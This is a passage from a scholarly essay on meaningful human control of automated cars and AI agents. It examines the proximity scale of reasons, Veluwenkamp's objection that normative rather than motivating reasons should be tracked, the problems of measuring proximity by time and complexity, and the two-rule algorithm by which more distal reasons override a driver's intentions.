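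They identify two ways in which the car failed to respond to the plan to arrive safely. Just before the crash, it did not detect the lorry crossing the road and so could not avoid it. Earlier in the trip, it did not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene either. It repeatedly prompted him to stay alert and ready to take over, but when he did not react, it had no fallback, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane.

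An engineer could describe the failure to perceive the lorry as a defect without mentioning anyone's reasons. The scale is more useful for analysing the earlier failure. Someone who looked only at proximal reasons might say that the car did what the driver wanted, because he wanted it to drive itself and it did. Taking his plan into account explains why the car should have responded to his silence. A driver who does not answer repeated warnings has given no new command, but his silence is evidence that it is unsafe to carry on as before.

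Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the result a control gap. In a conventional car, the driver himself forms the intentions that connect his plan to the car's movements. A dual-mode car lets him stop doing this for part of the trip but does not always act on his plan in his place. The control gap is separate from the responsibility gap that the tracing condition exposes. Better training might have helped the driver understand the car's limits, but the car would still have continued at speed when he did not respond.

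*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) extends the point from cars to AI systems that act on people's behalf. It cites the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly as an example of a reason a system can fail to track even if it responds perfectly to every proximal reason.

### More automation and more human control

From this analysis, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, as long as it makes the system respond better to the relevant human reasons. Dual-mode cars already respond to plans to some extent, since they can drive efficiently over long distances. But they respond less reliably to plans than to the driver's steering, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that fixing this requires better automation.

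The claim makes sense only if control comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out ideal conditions for meaningful human control, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat tracking and tracing as criteria for assessing how far a system has achieved it. A car can then come under more meaningful human control in one respect while the driver does less. Mecacci and colleagues explain that a distal reason is compatible with many courses of action, so a system that follows it can choose among them without necessarily reducing the control of the person whose reason it is. For example, a passenger who wants to get home safely loses little control if the car decides when to change lanes.

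Calvert and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the platoon and called it "somewhat paradoxical". They proposed that each lorry should follow the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with those of the lorry's own driver. Under this rule, every following driver, even an inattentive one, would have left at the correct exit automatically. This would take more automation than the original platoon had, and it would have served the drivers' plans better.

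Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that recognising reasons and conflicts between them may require a kind of intelligence that machines will not have soon. They argue that tracking is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, so people in the system can recognise some of the reasons and conflicts, and designers can build responsiveness into the technology in advance. For example, designers can make a car pull over when its driver stops responding. The car serves his plan to arrive safely without understanding it, because it only has to detect that he has not reacted. Such designs work better for reasons that nearly every driver shares, such as wanting to avoid a crash, than for reasons that vary, such as wanting to take a particular exit.

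The conclusion as stated is also limited to tracking, so a highly automated car that followed everyone's plans could still fail the tracing condition if nobody understood the car and accepted responsibility for it. Automation may also improve a car's response to one reason while weakening its response to another. A car that stops in the emergency lane while its driver is asleep follows his plan to arrive safely, but if he wakes up and wants to drive on, it may have to refuse his command. Whether he then has more or less control depends on how much each reason counts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate one policy with a two-rule algorithm that favours the more distal reason, but they allow that other policies could prioritise some proximal reasons.

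## Whether the scale should rank intentions or good reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call everything on the proximity scale a reason, including a driver's intention to brake, her plan to get home, a speed limit, and a society's concern for safety. Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions, plans, goals, norms and values are "strictly speaking not reasons at all". He finds the scale useful but thinks it ranks the wrong things, so a car could follow these things perfectly and still do what nobody had good reason to want.

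### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. Veluwenkamp follows Donald Davidson in treating it as a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire, that together cause an action and make sense of it. A normative reason, on the dominant view, is a fact that counts in favour of acting in a certain way, whether or not the person notices it. For instance, the fact that someone's grandmother is ill is a reason for him to visit her in hospital. We ask about a driver's motivating reason when we ask what her reason is for turning left, and about normative reasons when we ask whether there is any reason to turn left.

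In his main example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. This belief and desire are her motivating reason. But if it is going to stay dry, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. She can be mistaken about the weather or about what it gives her reason to do. If she makes neither mistake, the fact that counts in favour of taking the umbrella is also what she believes when she takes it.

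McHugh and Way (2022), in *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes*, define a motivating reason slightly differently, as a consideration in light of which someone responds, so the same consideration can be a reason of both kinds. On either definition, people can act on considerations that do not support what they do.

The umbrella example is stricter than it needs to be. A reliable forecast of rain is also a fact, and it arguably counts in favour of taking an umbrella even if the day turns out dry. Similarly, thick fog counts in favour of driving slowly even if the road ahead is empty. If normative reasons include facts about risk, a car could therefore follow them without knowing everything.

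One of the writers whose work Veluwenkamp criticises suggested to him that the scale might already separate motivating reasons, at the proximal end, from normative reasons, at the distal end. He replies that both kinds occur at every level. A driver may steer right because she believes this will take her off the motorway, and also because she believes it will get her an early night and so help her do well at work. She can be wrong about either, since the slip road may lead somewhere else and an early night may not help her career. A plan is therefore not a better reason than an intention just because it is more distal. For example, a robber's plan to reach the bank is more distal than his intention to stop at a red light, but it is not a better reason.

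### The argument from addiction

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the theories of responsibility behind it do. In those theories, people are responsible for what they do only if they can act for good reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction has good reasons to stop taking drugs and get a job, but she cannot act on them. She does act on motivating reasons, since she wants a temporary high and believes that the drug will give her one. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be in control, but she is not. Fischer and Ravizza, whose account of control inspired the tracking condition, must therefore mean normative reasons, and so must any theory that depends on theirs for its plausibility.

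Veluwenkamp therefore keeps the scale but wants designers to work with proximal and distal *normative* reasons. He makes the same correction to Steven Umbrello, who wrote that a smart home's climate control should vary with its users' moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp thinks it should vary with their reasons, because people can reason badly.

The example of the addict shows that a responsible person must be able to respond to good reasons, but not that every machine she uses must be able to as well. An ordinary car responds only to its driver's movements, but a competent driver is still in control of it, because she notices a child on the crossing and the car does what she intends. She and the car together respond to a normative reason, though the car alone does not. The theory can accept this, since it applies tracking to the whole sociotechnical system. But this works only while someone is paying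 attention. In the 2016 Tesla crash, the lorry across the road was an overwhelming reason to brake, and neither the driver nor the car responded to it.

Fischer and Ravizza also require only the ability to act on good reasons. Someone who has that ability and ignores those reasons is still responsible, since otherwise nobody could be blamed for wrongdoing. Veluwenkamp asks for more, saying that a system should vary with the normative reasons themselves. But if tracking required a weapon to follow good reasons, an obedient weapon used in an unlawful attack would fail the condition, and the commander who knowingly ordered the attack would seem to lack meaningful control over her crime. The original verdict, that she has control and is culpable, is easier to accept. The stronger requirement needs a separate moral argument, and Veluwenkamp suggests one, that a system that tracks the wrong kind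 of reason can do serious harm when more is at stake than a wet coat.

### Whether a good reason belongs to anyone

An intention always belongs to somebody, whereas a child on a crossing is a reason to brake but not obviously the driver's reason rather than the designer's. In the second half of his article, Veluwenkamp argues from this that tracking may be unable to show who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp starts from the premise that meaningful human control should let us identify who is responsible when a sociotechnical system causes harm. The demand for such control arose largely from worries like that of Robert Sparrow, who argued that it is wrong to send robots into war unless someone can justly answer for the deaths they cause. Veluwenkamp finds two questions in this worry, and an account of meaningful human control has to answer both. One is whether the appropriate person is responsible,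 and the other is whether we know who that is. Suppose a weapon counted as under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. The goal is lofty, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, we still could not tell who should answer for the death. His later *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

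Relying on what advocates of the theory have written, he next assumes that tracking plays an important role in attributing responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify the bearers of reasons because this shows which agents control a system and to what extent. The 2018 paper on truck platoons made drivers' responsibility depend on how fully their vehicles respond to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person with a car's behaviour without a direct causal link.

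The remaining premise is that tracking cannot play this role if all reasons are agent-neutral. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances, while an agent-relative reason refers back to the particular person who has it. Thomas Nagel introduced the distinction in 1970, under different names. Suppose a man has a reason to drive to see his mother. If the reason is that she is *his* mother, it is agent-relative. If the reason is only that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit anyone else who would enjoy it as much.

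Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to do whatever produces the most happiness, recognises only agent-neutral moral reasons. Some of its opponents hold that each person has a reason not to steal, even if her restraint leads others to steal more. That reason is agent-relative because it concerns her own conduct rather than the total number of thefts.

Suppose that utilitarianism is true and that a self-driving car tracks all the relevant reasons. To tell from this who is responsible for a crash, we would have to separate the operator's reasons from the designer's. We cannot do this, because any reason for the operator is also a reason for the designer. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory, as its advocates first defended it, is incompatible with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral. Motivating reasons do not raise this problem, because every belief or desire belongs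 to a particular person.

The argument is still relevant to people who reject utilitarianism, because most moral theories accept some agent-neutral reasons, and the reasons that matter most in a crash are likely to be among them. A pedestrian's life gives the passenger, the engineer and the road authority the same reason to want the car to stop. The passenger can brake, the engineer can improve a sensor and the road authority can move a crossing, but an observer can't tell from the car's stopping whose reason it tracked.

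This undermines the scale's pairing of each level with those who hold its reasons, from drivers at one end to governments and societies at the other. Normative reasons could still be ordered on a scale. The child on the crossing is a reason to brake now, while the number of children who live nearby is a reason for lower speeds on that street generally. But if both are reasons for everyone, every level is paired with the same people, and an engineer cannot use the scale to find out who is in control.

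The original scale includes laws, so it is not a consistent ranking of mental states either. On a scale of motivating reasons, a speed limit would have to be replaced by something like the aims of the legislators who voted for it, and those aims may have differed from one legislator to another.

### Ways out

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the theory three options. They can deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, but this means rejecting many versions of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They can define tracking in terms of motivating reasons. This rules out no moral theory, but they could no longer rely on the theories of responsibility that the addict illustrates and would need another justification for the tracking condition. Or they can give up the claim that tracking plays an important role in assigning responsibility. A system would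 still have to track the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them, but only the tracing condition would determine who is responsible. He thinks this last option is the most plausible.

Ranking good reasons instead of intentions would preserve the scale as a guide to how a car should behave, but not as a way to identify the people in control. The theory would also have to rely more on the tracing condition. Several people may understand a car and accept responsibility for it, and that condition provides no way to divide the responsibility among them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue instead that how far a person meets both conditions determines how suitable she is to bear responsibility, though the theory does not fix how much she bears.

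Another possible response is to deny that normative reasons are independent of what people want. Reason internalists do this by tying a person's reasons to her motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that some internalists mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be wrong for a car to follow her actual ones. Internalists who mean her actual motivations have to accept that a villain with no wish to reform has no reason to reform.

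In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum and three co-authors try to keep both normative reasons and their bearers by arguing that a reason can belong to someone through her role. In their example, the leader of a research group delegates her correspondence to an AI agent. As a member of her institution, she has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential, and as a supervisor, she has a reason to make time for her students. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that anyone would have, it applies to this AI agent because of her position, so an agent that tracks it tracks *her* reasons.

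On the road, the driver's reason might similarly be to keep watch, the manufacturer's to test sensors, and the road authority's to maintain signs. Baum and his co-authors admit that their answer covers only systems that track the reasons of someone with such a role. The roles may also matter more than the tracking. If we know whose job it was to test the sensors, we know whom to question when one fails, whether or not the car tracked that person's reasons. Their answer may therefore be closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred option than it first appears.

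### The case for keeping intentions

After 2019, the scale's proponents went on using "reasons" broadly. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include all of an agent's intentions, goals and plans, and Mecacci and colleagues include anything that motivates or explains an action. The journals had accepted both papers before Veluwenkamp's article appeared in November 2022, so neither is a reply to him. Both groups say they are interested in reasons with moral significance, but moral significance does not make a reason normative. An intention to run someone over, for example, matters a great deal to a moral evaluation but is not a good reason to do anything.

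One argument for the broad usage is practical. Santoni de Sio and colleagues want criteria that come as close as possible to something engineers can measure. Designers can ask drivers what they intend, or infer it from a chosen destination or a turn of the wheel, whereas no instrument measures whether a fact is a good reason for an action. But preliminary research by Santoni de Sio and colleagues suggested that drivers' intentions do not always match their behaviour. Many normative reasons are also facts that a car can detect, such as an obstacle in its lane, and it may detect them more easily than a plan. The car cannot detect how much each fact should count, but knowing everyone's intentions does not settle that either.

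Autonomy provides a better argument for ranking intentions. Mecacci and colleagues want traffic systems to respond as much as possible to the reasons of people on the road, to protect their freedom, autonomy and dignity. A car that followed only good reasons might take a passenger to the gym when she had asked for the pub. Defenders of normative reasons can reply that her choice is itself a good reason to go to the pub, and usually a decisive one. But somebody then has to decide when her choice is no longer decisive, and in practice this may well be the manufacturer. Mecacci and colleagues already object to cars that break traffic rules by design, because the companies that make them have no democratic authority to change the rules. They also describe their own scheme as neutral about which values people hold.

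Kozlovski also defends the broad usage, because values and norms may matter most in one design and preferences and goals in another. He mentions Veluwenkamp's distinction but leaves open which kind of reason tracking requires. His examples include both kinds, since a passenger's goals are states of mind, while the rain that should make a car adjust its speed is a fact about the road. He would also let a car ignore a passenger who wants to cause a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane, which requires judging whether the passenger's reason is good.

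Other recent work mostly ignores the dispute. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) recommends that cars take account of the reasoning behind human decisions instead of following fixed ethical rules. This is open to the objection that Veluwenkamp made to Umbrello. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines tracking as recognising and executing human moral intentions, but also requires designs to reflect relevant principles, norms and values. *CARE-Drive* (2026), a method for evaluating AI models that make driving decisions from images and text, defines tracking in seemingly normative terms, by the reasons that justify decisions. However, the method checks whether a model responds to reasons that someone has stated explicitly, which may be bad reasons.

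### A driver who is mistaken about the road

If a driver is mistaken only about the facts, her car may do the same thing whether the scale ranks intentions or good reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine Lucy, who distrusts automation and is driving herself home through dense fog. A wrecked car is blocking her lane, but she does not know this and would have kept straight on. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck.

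A car that tracked only Lucy's proximal intentions would have driven into the wreck. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain that her intention conflicted with her plan to get home safely, and that her car gives priority to the plan. Veluwenkamp holds that the wreck itself is a reason to swerve, whether or not she has noticed it. Both explanations lead to the same manoeuvre, and both depend on the car detecting the wreck. The car can put Lucy's plan ahead of her intention only because it has information she lacks.

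The two approaches give different results when the driver is mistaken about what matters. Suppose a man sees the wreck and the people standing beside it, but means to pass them at full speed because he thinks being on time is more important, and this conflicts with none of his plans. A car that tracked only his motivating reasons, proximal and distal, would let him do it, while one that tracked normative reasons would slow down, because the people's safety is a reason to do so even if he gives it no weight. On the original scale, the car might also slow down, but only because of someone else's reason, such as a law against dangerous driving. If no law or shared norm covered the case, the only reasons on that scale for slowing down would be the intentions of the people at risk.

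Cars can also be mistaken. Suppose that on a clear evening Lucy sees a sheet of cardboard in her lane and intends to drive over it, but the car's sensors register it as a solid obstacle. The normative reasons favour driving on, but the car can act only on its own estimate of the facts. If its designers told it to follow normative reasons regardless of her intentions, it would swerve and overrule Lucy, although she was right. Even someone who agrees with Veluwenkamp that intentions are not reasons should therefore want the car to treat hers as evidence. Designers would have to judge when that evidence is better than the car's own, as it may be on a clear evening but not in fog.

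## What proximity measures and where one level ends

Whether the scale ranks intentions or good reasons, its users need a way to decide which of two reasons is closer to a car's behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer several criteria, which mostly agree when all the reasons belong to one driver but conflict when the scale also includes the reasons of engineers and legislators.

### Time, complexity and directness

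The 2019 paper says that two factors, time and complexity, determine proximity. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, and according to a caption, complex reasons work only through more proximal ones. Veluwenkamp remarks that the paper does "not define this scale exactly". Both factors also have more than one meaning.

The vehicle on Mars shows one difficulty with using time to measure proximity. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue, the 14-minute delay leaves the order of reasons intact, at least if it affects them all equally, as it does the operator's plan to reach a hill and her intention to avoid a crater. But the designers may also have installed a rule that stops the vehicle when it tilts too far. They wrote the rule years before the operator started her shift, but it takes effect in a fraction of a second, much sooner than anything she can do from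 Earth. Whether the rule is nearer than her intention depends on whether we count from when someone formed the reason or from when it begins to act on the vehicle.

Time can also mean the period of behaviour that a reason covers. Mecacci and colleagues observe that complex reasons tend to influence a system over a longer time frame, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes reasons by the scope and time frame of the actions they apply to. The AI agent in its example, which handles a researcher's correspondence, also declines meetings for her. Each refusal is defensible because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral, but over a week most of the refusals go to students she is committed to supervising. Her commitment is a distal reason because it applies to the whole week, and no single refusal breaks it.

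Complexity is ambiguous as well. For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a complex reason is one with simpler reasons as its parts. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, a master's thesis that Mecacci supervised, counts a reason as more complex the less explicitly it specifies the actions that would carry it out. Wanting to lock a door leaves little room for interpretation, while not wanting a burglary specifies no action and affects behaviour only through more proximal reasons, such as wanting to lock the door. Reasons with many parts usually leave many actions unspecified, but a courier's route sheet that lists forty stops and every turning between them leaves almost none. It would be distal on the original meaning and proximal on Tiebosch's.

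The 2023 paper adds directness and distance in space. But Mecacci and colleagues spell out directness of explanation in terms of complexity and time frame, so it cannot decide the order when those two rank reasons differently. They also describe distal controllers as remote in both space and time. Ranking reasons by distance in space would give odd results. With a signal delay of 14 minutes, the operator is about 250 million kilometres from the Martian vehicle, yet her intention to avoid the crater is the standard example of a proximal reason. Someone who steers a car by remote control from an office across town also has a more proximal reason than a passenger asleep in the back who wants to get home.

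Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduce the scale as a "two-dimensional space". They do not name the dimensions, but time and complexity are the obvious candidates. Yet they also give each reason a single proximity value, and their diagram places reasons along a line. Combining two dimensions into one value requires a rule for how much extra time offsets how much extra complexity. They do not propose such a rule, and it is hard to see what would justify one.

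Mecacci and colleagues later describe proximity as an abstract and "fairly normative" unit of measurement, meant to help identify who controls a system and how far they are involved in its behaviour and responsible for it. But if measuring proximity already depends on judgements about responsibility, the scale cannot independently support those judgements. An investigator who placed the manufacturer's reasons close to a crash because she already blamed the manufacturer could not use that placement as evidence for the blame. The original aim was an objective framework that people could share even if they disagreed about which reasons a car should follow. This requires a criterion that both sides can apply with the same result.

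### Four reasons to slow down

A simple case shows how far the criteria agree. At twenty to six, a driver approaches a junction. She has switched on a cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front, but she handles turnings and traffic lights herself. The light turns red, the car in front slows down, and so does hers. Four reasons favour slowing down. She intends to turn right at the junction. She plans to be home by six, and the turning is on her way. An engineer set the following distance at two seconds. The law requires drivers to stop at red lights.

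The table ranks these reasons from nearest to most distant, with illustrative figures. Time runs from when somebody formed or enacted the reason. Each step of decomposition is one answer to the question "How?", asked until the answer is braking. The driver's aim of getting home by six is three steps from braking, because she will get home by six by taking this road, follow the road by turning right here, and turn by first braking. The engineer's setting needs no steps because it already specifies when to brake.

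| Reason | Time before the car slows | Steps down to braking | Acts through an intention of the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's intention to turn right | 10 seconds (1st) | 1 (joint 2nd) | It is one itself |
| Driver's plan to be home by six | 3 hours (2nd) | 3 (4th) | Yes, her intention to turn |
| Engineer's preset following distance | 4 years (3rd) | 0 (1st) | No |
| Law on red lights | 60 years (4th) | 1 (joint 2nd) | Yes, her intention to stop |

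All the criteria agree about the driver's own two reasons. Her intention to turn is more recent than her plan and takes fewer steps, and the plan acts through it. But the engineer's following distance is further than both of her reasons in time and nearer than both in steps. The law is the most distant reason in time, yet nearer than her plan in steps, because "stop at red" is much more specific than "be home by six". Three of the six pairs reverse their order when we measure proximity by steps of decomposition instead of time.

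The last column groups the reasons differently again. If reasons that act through the driver's intentions count as more distant than reasons that do not, the following distance ranks alongside her intention to turn, because the cruise control applies it without her. Under the stricter caption in the 2019 paper, a reason is more distant only than the particular reasons it acts through. The law acts through her intention to stop, not her intention to turn. On this reading, the plan and the intention to turn are the only pair in the table that can be ranked. The answers also depend on the car's equipment. If the car recognised traffic lights and stopped by itself, the law would not act through any of the driver's intentions, even though neither the law nor the driver had changed.

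Different figures would move some of the table's entries. A law that parliament passed last month would be more recent than the engineer's setting, and the driver may have aimed to be home by six every weekday for ten years. The law's purpose of preventing collisions is a separate and more general reason, just as the driver's wish to have dinner with her family is separate from her plan to be home by six, so the extra steps from that purpose don't count toward the law's total.

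Reversals can also occur within one person's reasons. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) discusses what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls implementation intentions, which are if-then plans to do a particular thing when a particular cue appears. For example, a driver might decide on Sunday to fill up when she passes the petrol station on Thursday. By Thursday her decision is four days old, but it is quite specific, and seeing the petrol station may trigger it automatically. The plan she made that morning to have a relaxed evening is more recent but much vaguer. Like the engineer's following distance, an implementation intention ties a specific response to a cue long before the cue appears.

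### What an ordered scale requires

Tiebosch concedes that it is difficult to assign exact values to reasons, but correctly argues that a relative scale does not need them. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification, an ordinal scale encodes rank but not the size of the intervals, as IEEE's *Measurement Theory* explains. But even an ordinal scale needs some way to establish the ranks. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs hardness scale, which is ordinal, by observing which can scratch which others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out. The proximity scale has no such test, only several criteria that can give different results.

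An ordinal scale has to be complete, meaning that for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. It also has to be transitive, so if the intention to turn is nearer than the plan and the plan is nearer than the law, the intention must be nearer than the law. In the table, time and steps of decomposition each satisfy both requirements, but combining them causes problems.

One option is to rank each pair of reasons by what most of the criteria support, but with three or more criteria this can break transitivity. Measured by time, the plan is nearest, then the following distance, then the law. Measured by steps, the following distance is nearest, then the law, then the plan. If a third criterion ranked the law nearest, then the plan, then the following distance, the majority ranking would be circular: two of the three criteria would put the plan nearer than the following distance,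 two would put the following distance nearer than the law, and two would put the law nearer than the plan.

A partial order avoids this problem by leaving some pairs unranked while remaining transitive. For example, we could call one reason nearer than another only if it is nearer in time or in steps and no further away on the other measure. The intention to turn is then nearer than both the plan and the law, and the following distance is nearer than the law. We cannot rank the following distance against either of the driver's own reasons, or her plan against the law.

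Strictly speaking, decomposition gives only a partial order, as a family tree does. A woman's grandmother comes before her mother in her line of descent, but neither comes before or after a stranger's mother. Similarly, the intention to turn right is part of the plan to get home but not part of the law on red lights. We can compare the plan and the law by counting steps, but only in the way that we can compare members of two unrelated families by counting generations.

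Treating reasons this way has some precedent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* draws on John Horty's formal theory of reasons, which uses partial orders, although Horty's orders concern which reasons defeat which others, not which are nearer to an action. A partial order would rank reasons by proximity only where the criteria support a ranking, but it would leave unresolved some of the conflicts that engineers care about most. For example, if the driver is late and wants to run the red light, a rule that refers to "the more distal reason" would not resolve the conflict.

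Users of the scale could restore a complete order by choosing one criterion. An accident investigator might choose time, to reconstruct the sequence of events. An engineer might prefer decomposition, which shows how much the car must still work out to act on a reason. But decomposition would put the law on red lights next to the driver's intention to turn, far from the social values that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio group it with.

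### Kinds, bearers and functions

People mostly use the scale to sort reasons into levels. They can sort a reason by its kind, by who has it, or by what it does.

The original levels are kinds of reason: intentions, plans, and norms and values. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, instead has four kinds: moral (such as respecting regulations), strategic (such as going home), tactical (such as overtaking) and operational (such as steering). On either list, the driver's intention to turn at the junction and plan to be home by six are different kinds of reason. The engineer's following distance is harder to place. It is perhaps most like an intention, since it is not a law, a social value or a plan for a particular trip, but it applies to thousands of cars for as long as they are on the road.

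Other researchers classify reasons by who holds them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, contrasts the distal reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation with the proximal reasons of the driver. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, based on expert interviews, also links the type of reason to the proximity of the people involved, and presents this as support for the 2019 model. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio originally made the weaker claim that certain agents typically have certain kinds of reason.

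The difference matters when one person has reasons at several levels. If the driver at the junction is also the engineer who set the following distance, three of the four reasons in the table are hers. Sorting by bearer would put all three on one level, although she formed them years apart and the car responds to them in different ways. Sorting by role would separate the following distance, which she chose as a designer, from her intention to turn, which she has as a driver. But it would not separate that intention from her plan to be home by six, because she has both as a driver.

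Safety raises the opposite problem, because people at every level hold this one value. The driver wants to arrive unhurt, the engineer chose two seconds to prevent collisions, the legislature passed the law on red lights for much the same purpose, and the pedestrian waiting at the junction presumably wants safety too. If we sort by kind, safety belongs at the distal end because it is a value, but if we sort by bearer, it belongs at every level and so does not distinguish between them. If reasons are states of mind, we might give the driver's concern for safety, the engineer's concern and so on separate places on the scale. But if the reason is the fact that a collision would injure people, Veluwenkamp's point that such a reason belongs to no one in particular still applies.

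Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, classifies intentions by their function. Distal intentions settle what to aim for, prompt planning, and later help keep the action in line with the person's reasons and values. Proximal intentions fit the plan to the situation as the person perceives it and start the action. Motor intentions determine the details of the movement, such as the grip on a cup, largely outside awareness. She also distinguishes them by content and timescale, but she adopts Mele's terms partly because the alternatives suggest the difference is only one of time. In her model, all three can be at work at once. The driver still has her plan to be home by six while she is turning, and if the road ahead is closed, the plan gives her a reason to look for another route. Not every action involves all three. A routine movement may start from a motor intention alone, and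 the person may notice it only once it is under way and decide to carry on.

Evidence can support the boundaries in a classification by function. Pacherie cites an experiment in which participants pointed at a green target and had to follow it if it jumped, but stop moving if it changed colour. When the target did both within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, they pointed at its new position instead of stopping. She takes this as evidence that motor intentions are not entirely under the control of proximal ones. If she is right, the boundary between the two is more than a matter of naming.

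Philosophers disagree about whether everything below that boundary is an intention. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, objects that some of what Pacherie calls motor intentions do not meet the requirements for intentions. As Mylopoulos and Pacherie summarise her objection, a person should have conscious access to her intentions, and they should connect with her other attitudes and be consistent with them. They reply that motor intentions meet the consistency requirement indirectly, because a person's higher intentions limit which motor intentions she forms and she normally detects and corrects any discrepancies. A similar question arises at the near end of the proximity scale. A driver makes many small steering corrections without noticing, and it is unclear whether a car that reproduces them is responding to any of her reasons.

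A reason can also break down into simpler ones without any of them belonging to a lower level of function. Mylopoulos and Pacherie give the example of someone who intends to attend a conference and therefore intends to arrange travel, book a room and pay the fee. These intentions are simpler than the intention to attend, but they are all still distal.

Sorting by function would put the engineer's following distance close to the car's behaviour because, like a motor intention, it governs small adjustments that nobody has to think about. This seems right, and it agrees with the count of steps. But Pacherie's model describes the mind of one person and has no separate level for values and rules of conduct, which she treats as standards that people's distal intentions help them to respect. On this approach, safety would be a standard for choosing a route, judging a gap and pressing the pedal,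 so it would not have a single place on the scale. To include laws, somebody would have to extend the model by specifying what laws do in traffic, such as limiting which plans people may carry out.

### Levels as conventions

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can reply that they never claimed the levels were natural divisions, since they let people draw as many distinctions as they need. If so, many borderline cases, such as whether overtaking is a plan or an intention, don't have to be settled.

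But if the boundaries are conventional, research teams that draw them differently cannot compare their results unless they list the particular reasons they tested. The levels are also less closely tied to the people who may be in control. Someone could redraw the boundaries so that a manufacturer's setting moves from the designers' level to the drivers' level, without changing who controls the car. To find out who controls it, we have to ask who has the reason and how the car responds to it.

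A convention can set boundaries between levels only if the reasons are already in order. Time and decomposition put the driver's plan to be home by six and the law on red lights in opposite orders, and no choice of boundary determines which is nearer. Users of the scale could settle the order by convention too, counting laws as more distant than plans however recent or specific the laws are. This is workable, and the published diagrams seem to rely on something like it. But laws would then be distal by stipulation, so anyone who wanted to give them priority because they are distal would first have to justify the stipulation.

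## Whether more distant reasons should override nearer ones

People can use the proximity scale to describe how reasons relate to one another, or to decide which of them a car should follow when they conflict. The second use needs an extra argument, because an engineer can accept that a law is more distant than a driver's intention without accepting that the law should take priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mainly use the scale to describe reasons, but in 2019 they also gave an example of a decision procedure, and Mecacci and colleagues gave another in 2023. In both procedures, the car follows the nearest reason unless a more distant one rules it out.

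### The two-rule algorithm

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine an engineer whose technology can recognise reasons and place them on the scale. She could program a car with two rules:

1. Respond to a reason only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Of the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Rule 1 excludes some reasons, and rule 2 determines which of the rest the car follows. The driver's immediate intentions therefore guide the car by default, but her plans, the law and social values can exclude them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say this policy seems to favour safety and society's rules over individual freedom and flexibility.

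Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the rules with Lucy, whose car steers her round a wreck in the fog, and with a second driver, John. At first Lucy's intentions to steer and accelerate don't conflict with any other reason, so rule 1 removes nothing and rule 2 selects them. Once the wreck blocks her lane, her intention to keep straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so rule 1 removes the intention, rule 2 selects the plan, and the car swerves round the wreck. After that the conflict is over, and Lucy has control again and chooses to stop in a safe spot and see what has happened. They add that if a regulation had banned manual driving as unsafe, it would have overridden her wish to drive in the first place.

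John passes the wreck at around the same time, tired after working late and with the autopilot on. His car steers round the wreck and begins to pull over. He knows he ought to help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, stops with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, while a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and offer help. John's intention to accelerate fits his plan to go home, but both conflict with the legal duty to rescue, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider more general and further away in time than either. Rule 1 removes the intention and the plan, so only the duty remains. The duty does not specify where to stop or whom to call, so the car's designers must have settled these details in advance.

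Lucy's car holds her to her own plan, and she would presumably be grateful. John's car enforces a duty against everything he wants that night, and doing so requires some legal or moral authority over him. The algorithm treats the two cases alike because it compares reasons only by how distal they are.

Even among one person's reasons, the more distant one should not always override the nearer one. Suppose Lucy plans to be home by eight, but sees a friend waiting at a bus stop and decides to pull over, although this will make her late. Her new intention conflicts with her plan, so rule 1 would remove it and the car would drive past. If we say instead that she has changed her plan, the car has to distinguish a driver who has changed her mind from one who has made a mistake. That distinction depends on whether she knows the relevant facts, not on how distant her reasons are. In the fog, Lucy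 would have given up her intention had she known about the wreck, whereas at the bus stop she knows everything relevant.

### The pyramid at the zebra crossing

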